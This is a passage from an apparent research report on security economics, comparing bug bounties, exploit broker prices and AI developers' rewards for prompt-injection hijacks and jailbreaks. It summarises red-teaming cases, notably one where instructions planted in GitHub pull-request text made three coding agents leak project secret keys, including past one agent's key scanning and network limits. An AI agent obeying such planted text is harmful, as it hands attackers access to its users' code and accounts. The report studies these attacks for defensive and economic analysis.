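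Some evidence supports the cost view. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* cites earlier research in which programs that paid more also received more reports. Google said it raised its mobile rewards in April 2024, by up to ten times in some categories, after gathering feedback from researchers. Reports of the most valuable flaws increased after the July 2024 change. In 2026, when AI had made flaws cheaper to find, Google cut some Chrome rewards, which also fits this view.

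A low reward may take years to cause visible trouble, however, because reports keep arriving. Wang and colleagues distinguish professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who notice a flaw while using a product or look for flaws as a hobby. They think most researchers are incidental. Incidental researchers need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising the reward beyond that hardly affects them. A company that pays too little may therefore lose professional researchers while still receiving many reports.

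Costs therefore have a limited role. Over several years, rewards for severe flaws probably can't stay below what professionals need to keep searching. Company policy determines how far above that level rewards go and how long the company takes to respond when that level rises. The delay can leave customers relying on an outdated figure for as long as eleven years.

### Facts that would decide between the two

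The most useful data would be how long researchers spent searching, including the searches that found nothing. Companies could ask for this when they pay. If payouts for equally harmful flaws rose with the hours spent finding them, that would support the cost view. Otherwise, the buyer's policy would be the better explanation.

Another useful test would be a product that becomes harder to break while the data it protects stays the same. On the cost view, professional reports should stop coming in until the company pays more. A company following the model of Gal-Or and colleagues would keep its reward the same or lower it, and accept fewer reports. To distinguish the two explanations, outsiders would need the number of serious reports, the number of skilled people searching, and the dates on which the company changed its rules, because a drop in reports could also mean that researchers had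 moved to a better-paying program.

Companies could also publish how they choose their bounty amounts. Gal-Or and colleagues advise them to start from their own estimates of what a break-in would cost and from outside evidence of what an exploit is worth to a criminal. If a company did this, customers would learn more from its payout table about the harm a break-in could cause than about how hard the product is to attack.

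Companies already record some of these facts. Oyama and colleagues note that a company's records show how many reports arrive, how long they take to process and how much the company pays out, but that no record contains an attacker's effort, cost or gain.

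## Whether bounties and broker prices pay for the same thing

Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain in 2026, while Crowdfense's latest known price list offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, twelve times as much. The two sums can't both be the cost of breaking into Chrome, but they may be prices for different products.

### Reports, flaws, chains and access

Pesoli and colleagues argue that people use the word "bug" for several products with different buyers. A candidate report is only a suspicion that a flaw exists. An accepted vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed, and it counts as exploitable only if there is a credible way to attack it. An exploit chain must also work under realistic conditions.

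Figures for the Firefox browser show how different a vulnerability report and a working exploit can be. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high-severity. Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build exploits, and got two crude ones that worked in a test environment with security features removed. That is about $2,000 per exploit, but Firefox's normal defenses would have limited the effect of both, so they would have been of little use to an attacker.

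A broker's client cares whether an exploit avoids detection and works on every version, but this matters little to a company that buys a report to fix the flaw. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the highest prices go to exploits that work remotely, need no action by the victim, break out of the app they start in, keep their access to the device, and run reliably without attracting attention.

Operation Zero has priced some of these qualities separately. *Zero-day broker Operation Zero offers up to $4 million for Telegram exploits* (Paganini, 2025) reports that it offered up to $500,000 for a one-click attack on Telegram, $1.5 million for a zero-click attack, and $4 million for a chain that could take over the whole device. A researcher might use the same Telegram flaw for both the zero-click attack and the full chain. The extra $2.5 million pays for the other flaws and the work of joining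 them.

A client who wants to read one official's messages may not need to own an exploit, because they can pay for access to that person's phone or email. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reproduces a leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. Another hundred phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. NSO could use the same exploits on all of them, so the price per phone depended on how many the client wanted to watch.

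### What moves the price of one exploit

Pesoli and colleagues list factors that affect price, such as exclusivity, legal risk and cheaper substitutes, but give no weights for them, so their account can be used to explain almost any price after the fact but not to predict one. Documented deals do show that these factors can change a price greatly while the cost of production stays the same.

The clearest case dates from 2007, when the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to the US government. According to the compilation of historical prices, one agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and paid $50,000 after the two sides dropped that condition. A different agency had offered $10,000. The highest offer was eight times the lowest for the same work.

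A seller can be paid more than once for the same exploit if the sales are non-exclusive. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015, bought three Adobe Flash exploits from one Russian developer for $39,000 to $45,000 each. Those sales were non-exclusive, so each price may be only part of what the exploit earned. Hacking Team paid more for exclusive deals, including $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit, but the comparison is rough because the software was different.

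OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) records the sanctions that the US Treasury imposed in February 2026 on people and companies linked to Operation Zero. Americans who do business with the broker now risk civil or criminal penalties. Attacker cost includes risk, so part of any higher price that Operation Zero now has to offer would be a real cost. But that cost comes from selling to Operation Zero, and a researcher who sold the same exploit to a Western government would not bear it.

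A cheap substitute limits what a buyer will pay for an exploit, however hard the exploit was to build. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 data breach report, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 22%, and by phishing in 16%. An intruder who can buy a password has little reason to pay for an exploit. The same applies to a prompt injection, because a buyer who wants access to someone's email has other ways to get it.

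### What changed hands

The table lists some deals whose prices are documented or at least reported. The Williams figures come from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and the others from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, which gathers them from leaks and press reports.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team and a Flash developer, 2013–2015 | $39,000 to $45,000 per exploit | Non-exclusive use |
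| FBI and Azimuth Security, 2016 | $900,000 | A way past the passcode of an iPhone |
| Operation Zero and Williams, 2022–2025 | $1.3 million received, up to $4 million promised | Eight exploit components, with support |
| Chinese security agencies and i-Soon | $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox | Access to one email account |

The FBI reportedly paid $900,000 to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California. That falls between Zerodium's regular $500,000 offer at the time and its temporary $1 million offer. But Zerodium wanted exploits that could take over phones remotely, while the FBI already had the phone and needed only to get past its passcode. Because the products were different, the similar sums are not good evidence that broker offers resemble real prices.

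The Williams case gives more detail because prosecutors described his contracts in court papers, which the news site Zero Day summarizes in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams worked for Trenchant, a company formed partly from Azimuth, the firm that had opened the San Bernardino phone. His first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000. One from December 2023 promised $2 million, which prosecutors described as consistent with an offer the buyer had advertised that September. In June 2025, he agreed to sell another tool for an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000.

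The buyer generally agreed to pay only after confirming that the code worked, and to make later payments only if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A seller may have to adapt an exploit after an update to the targeted software, so part of the price is for maintenance. A bounty doesn't cover maintenance, because the company wants the exploit to stop working.

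*Confirmed Historical Prices* argues from the Williams case that brokers pay far less than they advertise, but it compares prices for different things. Operation Zero's $20 million maximum was for exploits that take over a phone, while the average of about $162,000 that Williams received was for each component. The $2 million contract suggests that the advertised and agreed prices were close for at least one tool. Williams then received less than the agreed amounts, partly because the FBI confronted him before the last payments were due.

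Even the $1.3 million figure may be lower than the total paid. Zero Day notes that the court papers mention upfront payments of more than $1.3 million, and the Treasury's announcement, which digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, refers to "millions of dollars" in cryptocurrency.

The tools were worth much more to their owner. The Department of Justice said that Williams had admitted causing his employer a loss of $35 million, and Zero Day reported that he had put that value on only two of the eight tools. The court ordered him to pay the employer and its parent company $10 million in restitution, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to repay. These sums measure what a thief accepted, what a broker promised and what the owner stood to lose, but not what Trenchant spent building the tools.

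The Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox for access alone, gained by whatever method worked. Reports also attribute this range to a US indictment. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists another contract, worth $55,000, for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. These prices are much lower than the price of a phone exploit, partly because a contractor can reuse its tools and often needs no zero-day. They are the most relevant prices in the table for assessing an AI agent that reads email, because a hijacked agent could give an attacker much the same access. They suggest what a successful hijack might be worth to a government client.

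### Two older studies of cost and price

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is one of the few sources on how much work an exploit takes. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. After finding a usable flaw, developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

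Pesoli and colleagues put the full cost of expert labor at $100 to $250 an hour. At $250 an hour, 22 eight-hour days of building work cost $44,000. This rough figure leaves out the time spent finding the flaw, the failed attempts and the testing equipment, and an exploit chain for a modern phone needs several flaws and much more work. Still, Hacking Team paid about that much for a Flash exploit that its developer remained free to sell to others. A developer who sold the same exploit several times could have earned far more than the building work cost.

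The long lifespan of these exploits is another reason their price can differ from the cost of building them. A client who expects to use an exploit for several years can spread its price over many targets, so it may be worth buying even at far more than the cost of labor. Competition between sellers would push the price back toward cost, but few people can build such exploits, and secrecy makes it hard for sellers to compare offers.

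Criminal markets sell a different product again. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) covers 89 exploits that vendors advertised between 2010 and 2017 on a Russian-language forum, given the pseudonym RuMarket. Most attacked flaws that were already public, rather than zero-days, so buyers relied on people who had not installed the updates. Half of the exploits sold on their own appeared more than 75 days after the flaw became public.

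Criminal prices for exploits ranged from about $150 to $8,000, with a median of roughly $2,000. Allodi compared them with Google's bounties for Chrome, most of which were $1,000 or less, and concluded that bounties were level with criminal prices or lower. It is hard to read either price as a cost, because similar sums paid for different work. Google paid for reports of unknown flaws, and finders did not always have to build an exploit. Criminal buyers paid for finished exploits of flaws that somebody else had found.

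Many bounties depend on a flaw's severity, but Allodi found no evidence that exploit prices on RuMarket rose with the flaw's severity score. Age mattered more, at least for some products. Exploits for Oracle's Java software lost about 1.4% of their price for each 1% increase in age, while those for Microsoft and Adobe products kept their value much longer, perhaps because users of those products were slower to update. These figures are approximate because vendors often sold exploits in packages, and Allodi divided each package's price equally among its exploits.

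Forum vendors ask much more for exploits that nobody else knows about. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded asking prices of $105,000 for an attack on the website software WordPress and $200,000 for one on Microsoft's Exchange email server. These are asking prices rather than sales, and the products differ from the ones Allodi studied. But a zero-day exploits a flaw that updates have not yet fixed, which could account for much of the price difference.

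### Whether anyone buys prompt injections

If brokers or criminals bought prompt injections, their prices would provide a comparison for what AI developers pay. At least one outside buyer exists, although it is on the defenders' side. Mozilla's *0Din* (2024) announced a bounty program that pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, including prompt injections. The program's current rules, in 0DIN's *Program Scope*, cover AI applications and agents as well as the underlying models. A report about an application must describe an attack that starts with a prompt injection and ends in an unauthorized action, such as reading or changing data.

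0DIN offers between $1,000 and $5,000 for an injection that makes an application reveal private data. Its four general reward levels run from $500 to $15,000. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program* advertises "real-time GenAI intelligence on emerging threats" alongside the rewards, so 0DIN seems to value the reports partly as a way to protect other organizations. It therefore sets prices as a defender with a budget, and those prices have the same weakness as a software company's own bounties.

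Three web searches and a review of published accounts of brokers' price lists turned up no broker that lists a price for prompt injections. This limited check did not include reading each broker's own list or a dedicated search of criminal forums. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compiled public price lists from several buyers as of early 2026, and the categories it discusses include attacks on network equipment and on users' own devices. Brokers may also buy things they don't advertise.

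There are signs of interest in related attacks. According to the Treasury announcement that digicat reposted, Operation Zero tried to develop ways to extract personal information and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications. The Treasury does not say whether prompt injection was one of them. Criminals make money from AI systems in other ways too. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes attackers who search the internet for unprotected AI servers and start trying to exploit them within hours. They want access to the servers and don't need to fool a model.

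If there really is no market, a natural explanation is that hijacks are so easy to make that they aren't worth buying. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* gives this some support, since most of the malicious users it studied got AI models to comply without sophisticated techniques. But those users were jailbreaking models they were talking to directly. An attacker who hides instructions in an email usually can't see how the agent responds and has to get past any filters and limits on its tools, so a hijack probably takes more effort.

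Low cost alone would not prevent a trade in hijacks. Vendors on RuMarket sold exploits for as little as $150 and rented out kits of several exploits at a median price of $400 for a few weeks. Buyers paid to save themselves the work. For low cost to explain the missing market, hijacking would have to be so easy for ordinary criminals that even a ready-made $150 hijack saved them no work.

A hijack might also stop working too soon, because an AI developer can change its model or filters at any time, and the new version may respond differently to the same text even if nobody has reported the attack. The exploits in the RAND study, by contrast, lasted for years. Sellers of exploits that may soon stop working have found ways to share this risk with buyers. The payments to Williams depended partly on whether his code kept working, and exploit kit vendors replace old exploits as part of the rental.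 A short life should lower the price of a hijack and push sellers toward subscriptions, but it would not necessarily end the trade.

Buyers may worry that a hijack will not stay exclusive, because anyone who receives the malicious email can reuse or report its text. But exploits leak too. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he kept selling. Hacking Team's Flash purchases also show that buyers will accept a non-exclusive exploit. Loss of exclusivity therefore seems a weak explanation by itself, though it would be a serious problem for governments that want to spy unnoticed.

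Sellers can also have trouble proving that an exploit is real without giving it away. On RuMarket, a vendor could name a flaw's public identification number, and buyers could check what the flaw allowed. Netragard's clients agreed on a price from a description alone. A detailed description of a prompt injection may give away most of what is being sold, because a buyer who learns the idea can write a new version without paying. RuMarket's administrators blocked one vendor from selling a $3,000 exploit on the grounds that it was already public or soon would be. A prompt injection could be in the same position once its first buyer has it.

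The remaining explanation is that demand is new. Until recently, few agents could send money or read confidential files, so attackers had little reason to buy hijacks. The i-Soon prices are partial evidence against this, since they show that government clients already pay five-figure sums for a single inbox. A contractor who got into an inbox by hijacking the owner's AI assistant could charge for the access and not mention the method. Hijacks may therefore already be sold as part of such services, without a separate price.

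Of these explanations, only the one that hijacks are cheap to produce is directly about the attacker's costs. The others concern how long a hijack lasts, who else has it and who wants it, although a short life also raises the cost of keeping access. A hijack that is expensive to produce can go unsold for any of those other reasons, so the lack of a broker price is weak evidence that hijacks are cheap. Similarly, if a broker begins to advertise for hijacks once agents routinely handle payments, its first price may reflect new demand, even if an attacker needs no more time or skill than before.

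## What AI developers pay for prompt injection

No broker is known to list a price for hijacking an AI agent, so most of the published prices come from the companies that develop the agents. Google's top reward for a hijack is $30,000 with bonuses, and OpenAI's was $7,500 when it opened its program. Most publicly known payouts are much smaller, including one of $100 for a flaw rated critical.

### What the companies will pay for

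Google opened a separate program for AI products in October 2025 and divided the products into three tiers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications in the flagship tier. The standard tier includes the developer tool AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, and most other AI features fall into the third. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. An exceptional report can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

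SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are outside the program's scope. The exclusion probably covers only people who inject text into their own sessions, since a hijack is the obvious way to make someone else's assistant alter their account. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares several developers' terms, gives an example of an attack Google does pay for, a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do things the recipient never intended. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, made the same distinction. An injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account, but a jailbreak in the researcher's own session did not.

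OpenAI now pays for some model safety problems that it originally kept out of its bounty program. When it first offered bounties of up to $20,000 in 2023, it asked researchers to report these problems on a separate form, reasoning that they are not discrete bugs, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 it opened a public safety bounty program alongside the older security program for conventional flaws. The top safety reward is $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must recommend a remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

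Anthropic advertises its largest AI reward for jailbreaks, and its ordinary security program has paid for at least one hijack. The table compares the programs whose sums are public.

| Program | Pays for | Leaves out | Test of reliability | Posted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Changing or leaking a victim's data, lasting manipulation of a victim's assistant, model theft | Jailbreaks, false answers, injections into one's own session | Clear harm; the earlier rules also weighed the attack's probability | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
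| OpenAI, safety | Third-party hijacks, other harmful acts by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets | Jailbreaks, and rule-breaking answers that do no real harm | Works at least 50% of the time, with some exceptions | $250 to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Conventional flaws, such as access beyond a user's permissions | Safety problems, which go to the program above | A reliable demonstration can raise the payout | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
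| OpenAI, biology campaign in 2026 | One jailbreak that works on five biology questions | Anything else; only approved researchers can enter | Must work on all five questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Anything else; only approved researchers can enter | Must work across a wide range of questions | Up to $35,000 |

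OpenAI offers more than three times as much for a biology jailbreak as for a hijack, while Google pays up to $20,000 for a hijack and nothing for a jailbreak. If difficulty set these prices, companies should rank the two attacks in roughly the same order. The comparison isn't exact, because Google excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that works on a whole set of questions is much harder to find than one that works once. But Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their largest jailbreak rewards for questions about biological weapons, so they are probably paying to prevent a particular harm.

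Anthropic's jailbreak rewards have risen, as Schechter's theory would predict for a system that was getting harder to break. The forum post records a maximum of $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, and the maximum is now $35,000. But Anthropic also changed the task. In 2024 it paid for answers about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it dropped cyberattacks and kept the offer open for only about a week. The latest version covers only biology. The increases could reflect better defenses, a narrower task or more concern about the information newer models contain.

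### The 50% rule

OpenAI's safety program is unusual in stating how often a hijack must work. Suppose an attacker's message hijacks an agent only 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a hijack that works 5% of the time has a 51% chance of working at least once in 14 messages, although sending more messages makes it more likely that somebody notices. OpenAI would normally pay nothing for this hijack, because its bounty rules require a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. The bounty is therefore a price for a reliable hijack, and a much cheaper, less reliable one may be good enough for an attacker.

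The rule's strictness depends on how many times the staff try the attack. If they try it 20 times and require 10 successes, a hijack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about a quarter of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 13% of the time. OpenAI did not give a number of trials when it announced the program.

The forum post argues that 50% is far too high a bar, because a serious attack can do great damage even if it works only once. The post also quotes program rules under which OpenAI will accept less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

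A threshold is practical because OpenAI's engineers need to know whether a fix has worked. If a hijack used to succeed half the time and now fails five times in a row, there is only a 3% chance of that happening without any real improvement. For a hijack that used to succeed 2% of the time, the engineers would need about 170 failures in a row to be as confident. The threshold therefore limits the testing needed to check reports and repairs, and has little to do with the success rate an attacker needs.

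Google's earlier rules instead based rewards on an attack's impact and probability, both rated by a panel. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high, $3,133.70 to $5,000 if medium, and $1,337 if low. An attack counted as less probable if the attacker first needed something hard to get, such as access to the victim's device, or if the victim was likely to notice. A researcher could earn about ten times as much for an attack that was easy to carry out as for an equally harmful one that was difficult. The panel could pay extra for unusually clever findings, but otherwise rewards did not account for the work of finding the attack.

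### One technique and three payouts

The best-documented payouts for hijacks come from a case in which one technique worked on three companies' agents. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three can work on software projects hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and they run in the same environment as the project's secret keys, which give access to its code and to paid AI services. Security engineer Aonan Guan, later joined by researchers from Johns Hopkins University, planted instructions in the text, and each agent revealed keys where an outsider could read them.

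Anthropic received the first report in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive keys, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the report's severity rating, already critical, from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic then blocked one command the attack had used and added security advice to the tool's documentation.

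Google paid $1,337 and credited five people. Guan's account doesn't explain the amount, but 1337 is an old hacker joke, a way of writing "leet" (elite) in digits. The same amount appears in Google's earlier reward table, for instance for an attack with medium impact and medium probability. Google may have used newer rules by then, but the sum clearly comes from a price list rather than an estimate of hours worked.

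GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan responded with evidence from the product's own code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and described the payment as thanks for prompting useful internal discussions. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme that July, so the award was made under the earlier arrangement.

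The largest of the three payouts, Google's, was 13 times the smallest, Anthropic's, even though the same technique worked on both companies' agents. The payouts therefore don't measure what it costs to attack each agent.

The payouts don't consistently rise with the difficulty of the attack. Copilot had three protections that the other two agents lacked: it kept secret keys out of some of the agent's processes, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three, which took more work than the attack on Anthropic's tool, but GitHub paid less than half of what Google did. Guan doesn't say how long the attacks took. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues use for expert labor, all three payouts together would cover between 8 and 19 hours of work, and several people worked on the project.

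Differences in harm do not explain the payouts much better. The attacks stole similar keys, and as The Next Web points out, a thief can do the same damage with a key however it was stolen. Anthropic rated its flaw critical but paid the least. That rating may overstate the practical risk, because GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from changes that outsiders propose, so only projects with looser settings were exposed. Google and GitHub have not published their estimates of the harm and may have judged it differently.

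The report to Anthropic earned the least, even though it came first, when the technique was newest. This makes it less likely that GitHub paid little because the technique was no longer new, though companies seldom pay for reports of problems they already know about.

The companies' explanations suggest that payouts depended on whether they regarded the problem as theirs to fix. Anthropic had not built the tool to resist injection, and GitHub had already accepted the weakness as part of its design. A company that buys reports to remove flaws gains little from one it can't or won't act on. OpenAI's terms also favor reports that help it fix flaws. Its top safety reward is for reports that recommend a remedy, and for harmful flaws outside its listed categories it asks for "discrete remediation steps".

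Google is a partial exception. It paid the most, and the report fitted an existing category because Google already paid for data leaks through its AI products. But its repair was also incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* quotes Guan as saying, after the disclosure, that Google had only added warnings to the agent's instructions and left its tools unchanged. According to Guan, Anthropic's tool also remained open to the attack in principle, although the attacker would need new wording. Schechter's lower limit on cost requires the company to fix what it buys, so none of the three payouts can serve as that limit while the weakness remains.

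Outsiders know about these awards only because Guan published them. The Next Web reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. Known payouts are therefore an unrepresentative sample, since researchers have most reason to publicize awards that seem insultingly low, and companies those that seem generous.

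### Counts and averages

Program-wide totals are less affected by what people choose to publicize. OpenAI's safety program runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that displays the number of awards and their recent average. A few days after the program's launch in March 2026, Bugcrowd showed two awards averaging $500, as Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. By the time of the forum post, there had been six awards, and the average for the previous three months was $250. Since that is the program's minimum, every award in those months must have been $250. 0DIN's minimum is twice as high.

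Six awards is a small number for agents that so many people use. According to the post, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but few researchers may know about the program, or OpenAI may interpret its terms narrowly to save money. The two figures fit all three explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why, which it does not publish.

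Research on other agents gives some reason to doubt that robustness fully explains the small number of awards. The Next Web cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attackers who adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time. OpenAI's products may be better protected than those agents. But if they are even somewhat similar, a skilled researcher could probably hijack them, and the small number of awards would reflect the 50% rule, the modest rewards or a lack of interest.

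By October 2025, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, the event accounts for more than nine-tenths of everything Google had paid for AI flaws by then. Google may count the two totals differently, but it probably paid little for AI flaws through its open program.

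The Tokyo event paid about $5,700 per report, more than eleven times the early average at OpenAI. The gap is weak evidence about whether Gemini is harder to hijack than ChatGPT, because Google chose the participants and brought them together to work on its AI products, whereas anyone can send OpenAI a report of a minor problem. The Tokyo reports may also have included conventional flaws in AI products. Still, Google paid thousands of dollars per report for AI flaws when experts were looking for them, so the small awards elsewhere don't show that AI flaws are always worth little to a company.

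### Hijacks and ordinary flaws at the same company

Rewards at different companies vary with budget, generosity and reputation as well as difficulty. Comparing one company's rewards for hijacks and conventional flaws removes much of that variation, since the company sets both under similar legal terms. The $50,000 in the table is Google's 2024 reward for a Gmail takeover. The OpenAI figures come from the launch of its safety program.

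| Comparison | AI flaws | Conventional flaws | Conventional divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, posted maximum for harming a user's account | $20,000 | $50,000 | 2.5 |
| Google, average per report at 2025 events in Tokyo (AI) and Sunnyvale (cloud) | about $5,700 | about $12,300 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, posted maximum | $7,500 | $100,000 | 13 |
| OpenAI, average payout | $500 | $591 | 1.2 |

Conventional flaws earn more in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. OpenAI's maximum payout for a conventional flaw was 13 times its maximum for a safety flaw, but its average payout for conventional flaws was only 18% higher. The posted maximum is for a rare, disastrous flaw, and the average is $591 because most of the conventional flaws researchers report are minor. The safety average is also unreliable, because it is based on two awards and had fallen to $250 by the time of the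 forum post.

The gap between OpenAI's security and safety rewards has probably widened since. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, on average more than quadrupling the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. The ordinary maximum for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is now $30,000, though exceptional findings can still earn $100,000. If the safety rewards haven't changed, that $30,000 is four times the top reward for a hijack.

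Hijacks may well cost less to produce than conventional exploits, but their lower payouts could also reflect a difference in harm. Someone who takes over a Gmail account can read everything in it, reset the owner's passwords on other sites, and keep access until the owner notices. A hijacked assistant can do only what its tools allow, sometimes only while the victim is using it, and the attack may fail.

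Suppose a hijack could do the same damage as a Gmail takeover but worked only half the time. A company that paid in proportion to expected harm and offered $50,000 for the takeover would offer $25,000 for the hijack. Google offers $20,000, so a difference in reliability alone could explain most of the gap, even if both attacks took the same effort to find. Google has not said that it calculates rewards this way, but because it might, the gap is not good evidence about how difficult each attack is to find.

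The largest payout in this comparison is the $250,000 that Google paid for a complete Chrome exploit chain, as Cubbins reported. That is more than eight times its top reward for a hijack, including bonuses. The chain was probably harder to build than most hijacks, but the potential harm was also greater because Chrome has an enormous number of users, so the difference in payouts may not reflect difficulty alone.

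Expected harm doesn't fully predict the payouts either. Google's AI program pays at most $5,000 for the theft of model parameters, a quarter of its maximum for altering one user's account, although the theft of a leading model would presumably cost Google far more. Google may pay more in practice, because a single panel now reviews each report and gives the highest reward under either the abuse or the security table.

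The way companies sort reports also makes the comparison less reliable. OpenAI's staff can move a report between its safety and security programs. If a hijack succeeds partly because a tool fails to check the user's permissions, OpenAI might treat it as a conventional flaw and pay for it from the security program, which has a higher maximum. The safety program would then pay mainly for hijacks that have no ordinary fix, and its average payout would understate what OpenAI pays for hijacks overall.

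A better test would compare payouts for attacks that cause the same harm. Suppose two researchers each find a way to read a stranger's email through the same assistant, one by exploiting a missing permission check and the other by prompt injection. If both attacks were equally reliable and the company paid the second researcher less, harm could not explain the difference.

Google's AI program sets rewards mainly by what the attack achieves and which product it affects. If Google applied that principle consistently, it would pay the same amount for two attacks that achieved the same thing against the same product, even if one took a researcher an afternoon and the other took a year.

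## Whether higher rewards bring better findings

Suppose Google doubled its $20,000 reward for hijacking an assistant and still nobody claimed it. Customers would learn something about the assistant only if the larger reward had made skilled people search harder. Schechter's measure assumes that higher rewards have this effect, and the best test of that assumption comes from conventional flaws. On July 11, 2024, Google raised the top posted reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010, and Wang and colleagues compared what researchers reported before and after the change.

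### How the study worked

The team used Google's internal records from January 2023 to December 2024, which cover eighteen months before the increase and six months after it. It counted 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers, though the monthly averages in the paper add up to 927. It left out flaws found through grants and invitation-only events. Google ran several such programs after the increase, which may have drawn top researchers away from ordinary searching, so the study probably understates the effect of the new rewards.

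The timing made the effect of higher rewards easier to isolate. The team knew of no major reward change at a competing company in those months, though it could not check every company or exploit broker. AI tools for finding flaws were also not yet widely used.

Reports can also rise because Google releases more code or because bug hunting becomes more popular. The team therefore compared the main program with two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. Over the same two years, 199 researchers reported 367 flaws to these two programs. Few people worked in both the main program and the other two, so the higher rewards probably didn't draw researchers away from the comparison programs.

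### More flaws, and more valuable ones

Reports to the main program rose 37% after the reward increase, from 35.4 flaws a month to 48.3. Reports to the comparison programs rose 11%. When the team reran the analysis as if one of the comparison programs had raised its rewards, the gap between programs did not widen in the same way.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two monthly averages (*p* = 0.007), but reports might have been rising anyway. To check, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months from July on, and looked for a jump between the lines at July. They estimated a jump of 13 flaws a month, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 28.6, so there may have been no jump. A test for a steeper slope after July was also inconclusive. They conclude that they lack firm evidence that the reward increase caused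 the overall rise.

Six months may be too short to see the effect of higher rewards, since a flaw can take months to find. Google also opened a separate Cloud program in October 2024, and the publicity alone may have attracted reports. When the team removed Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the main program's total, the overall rise disappeared.

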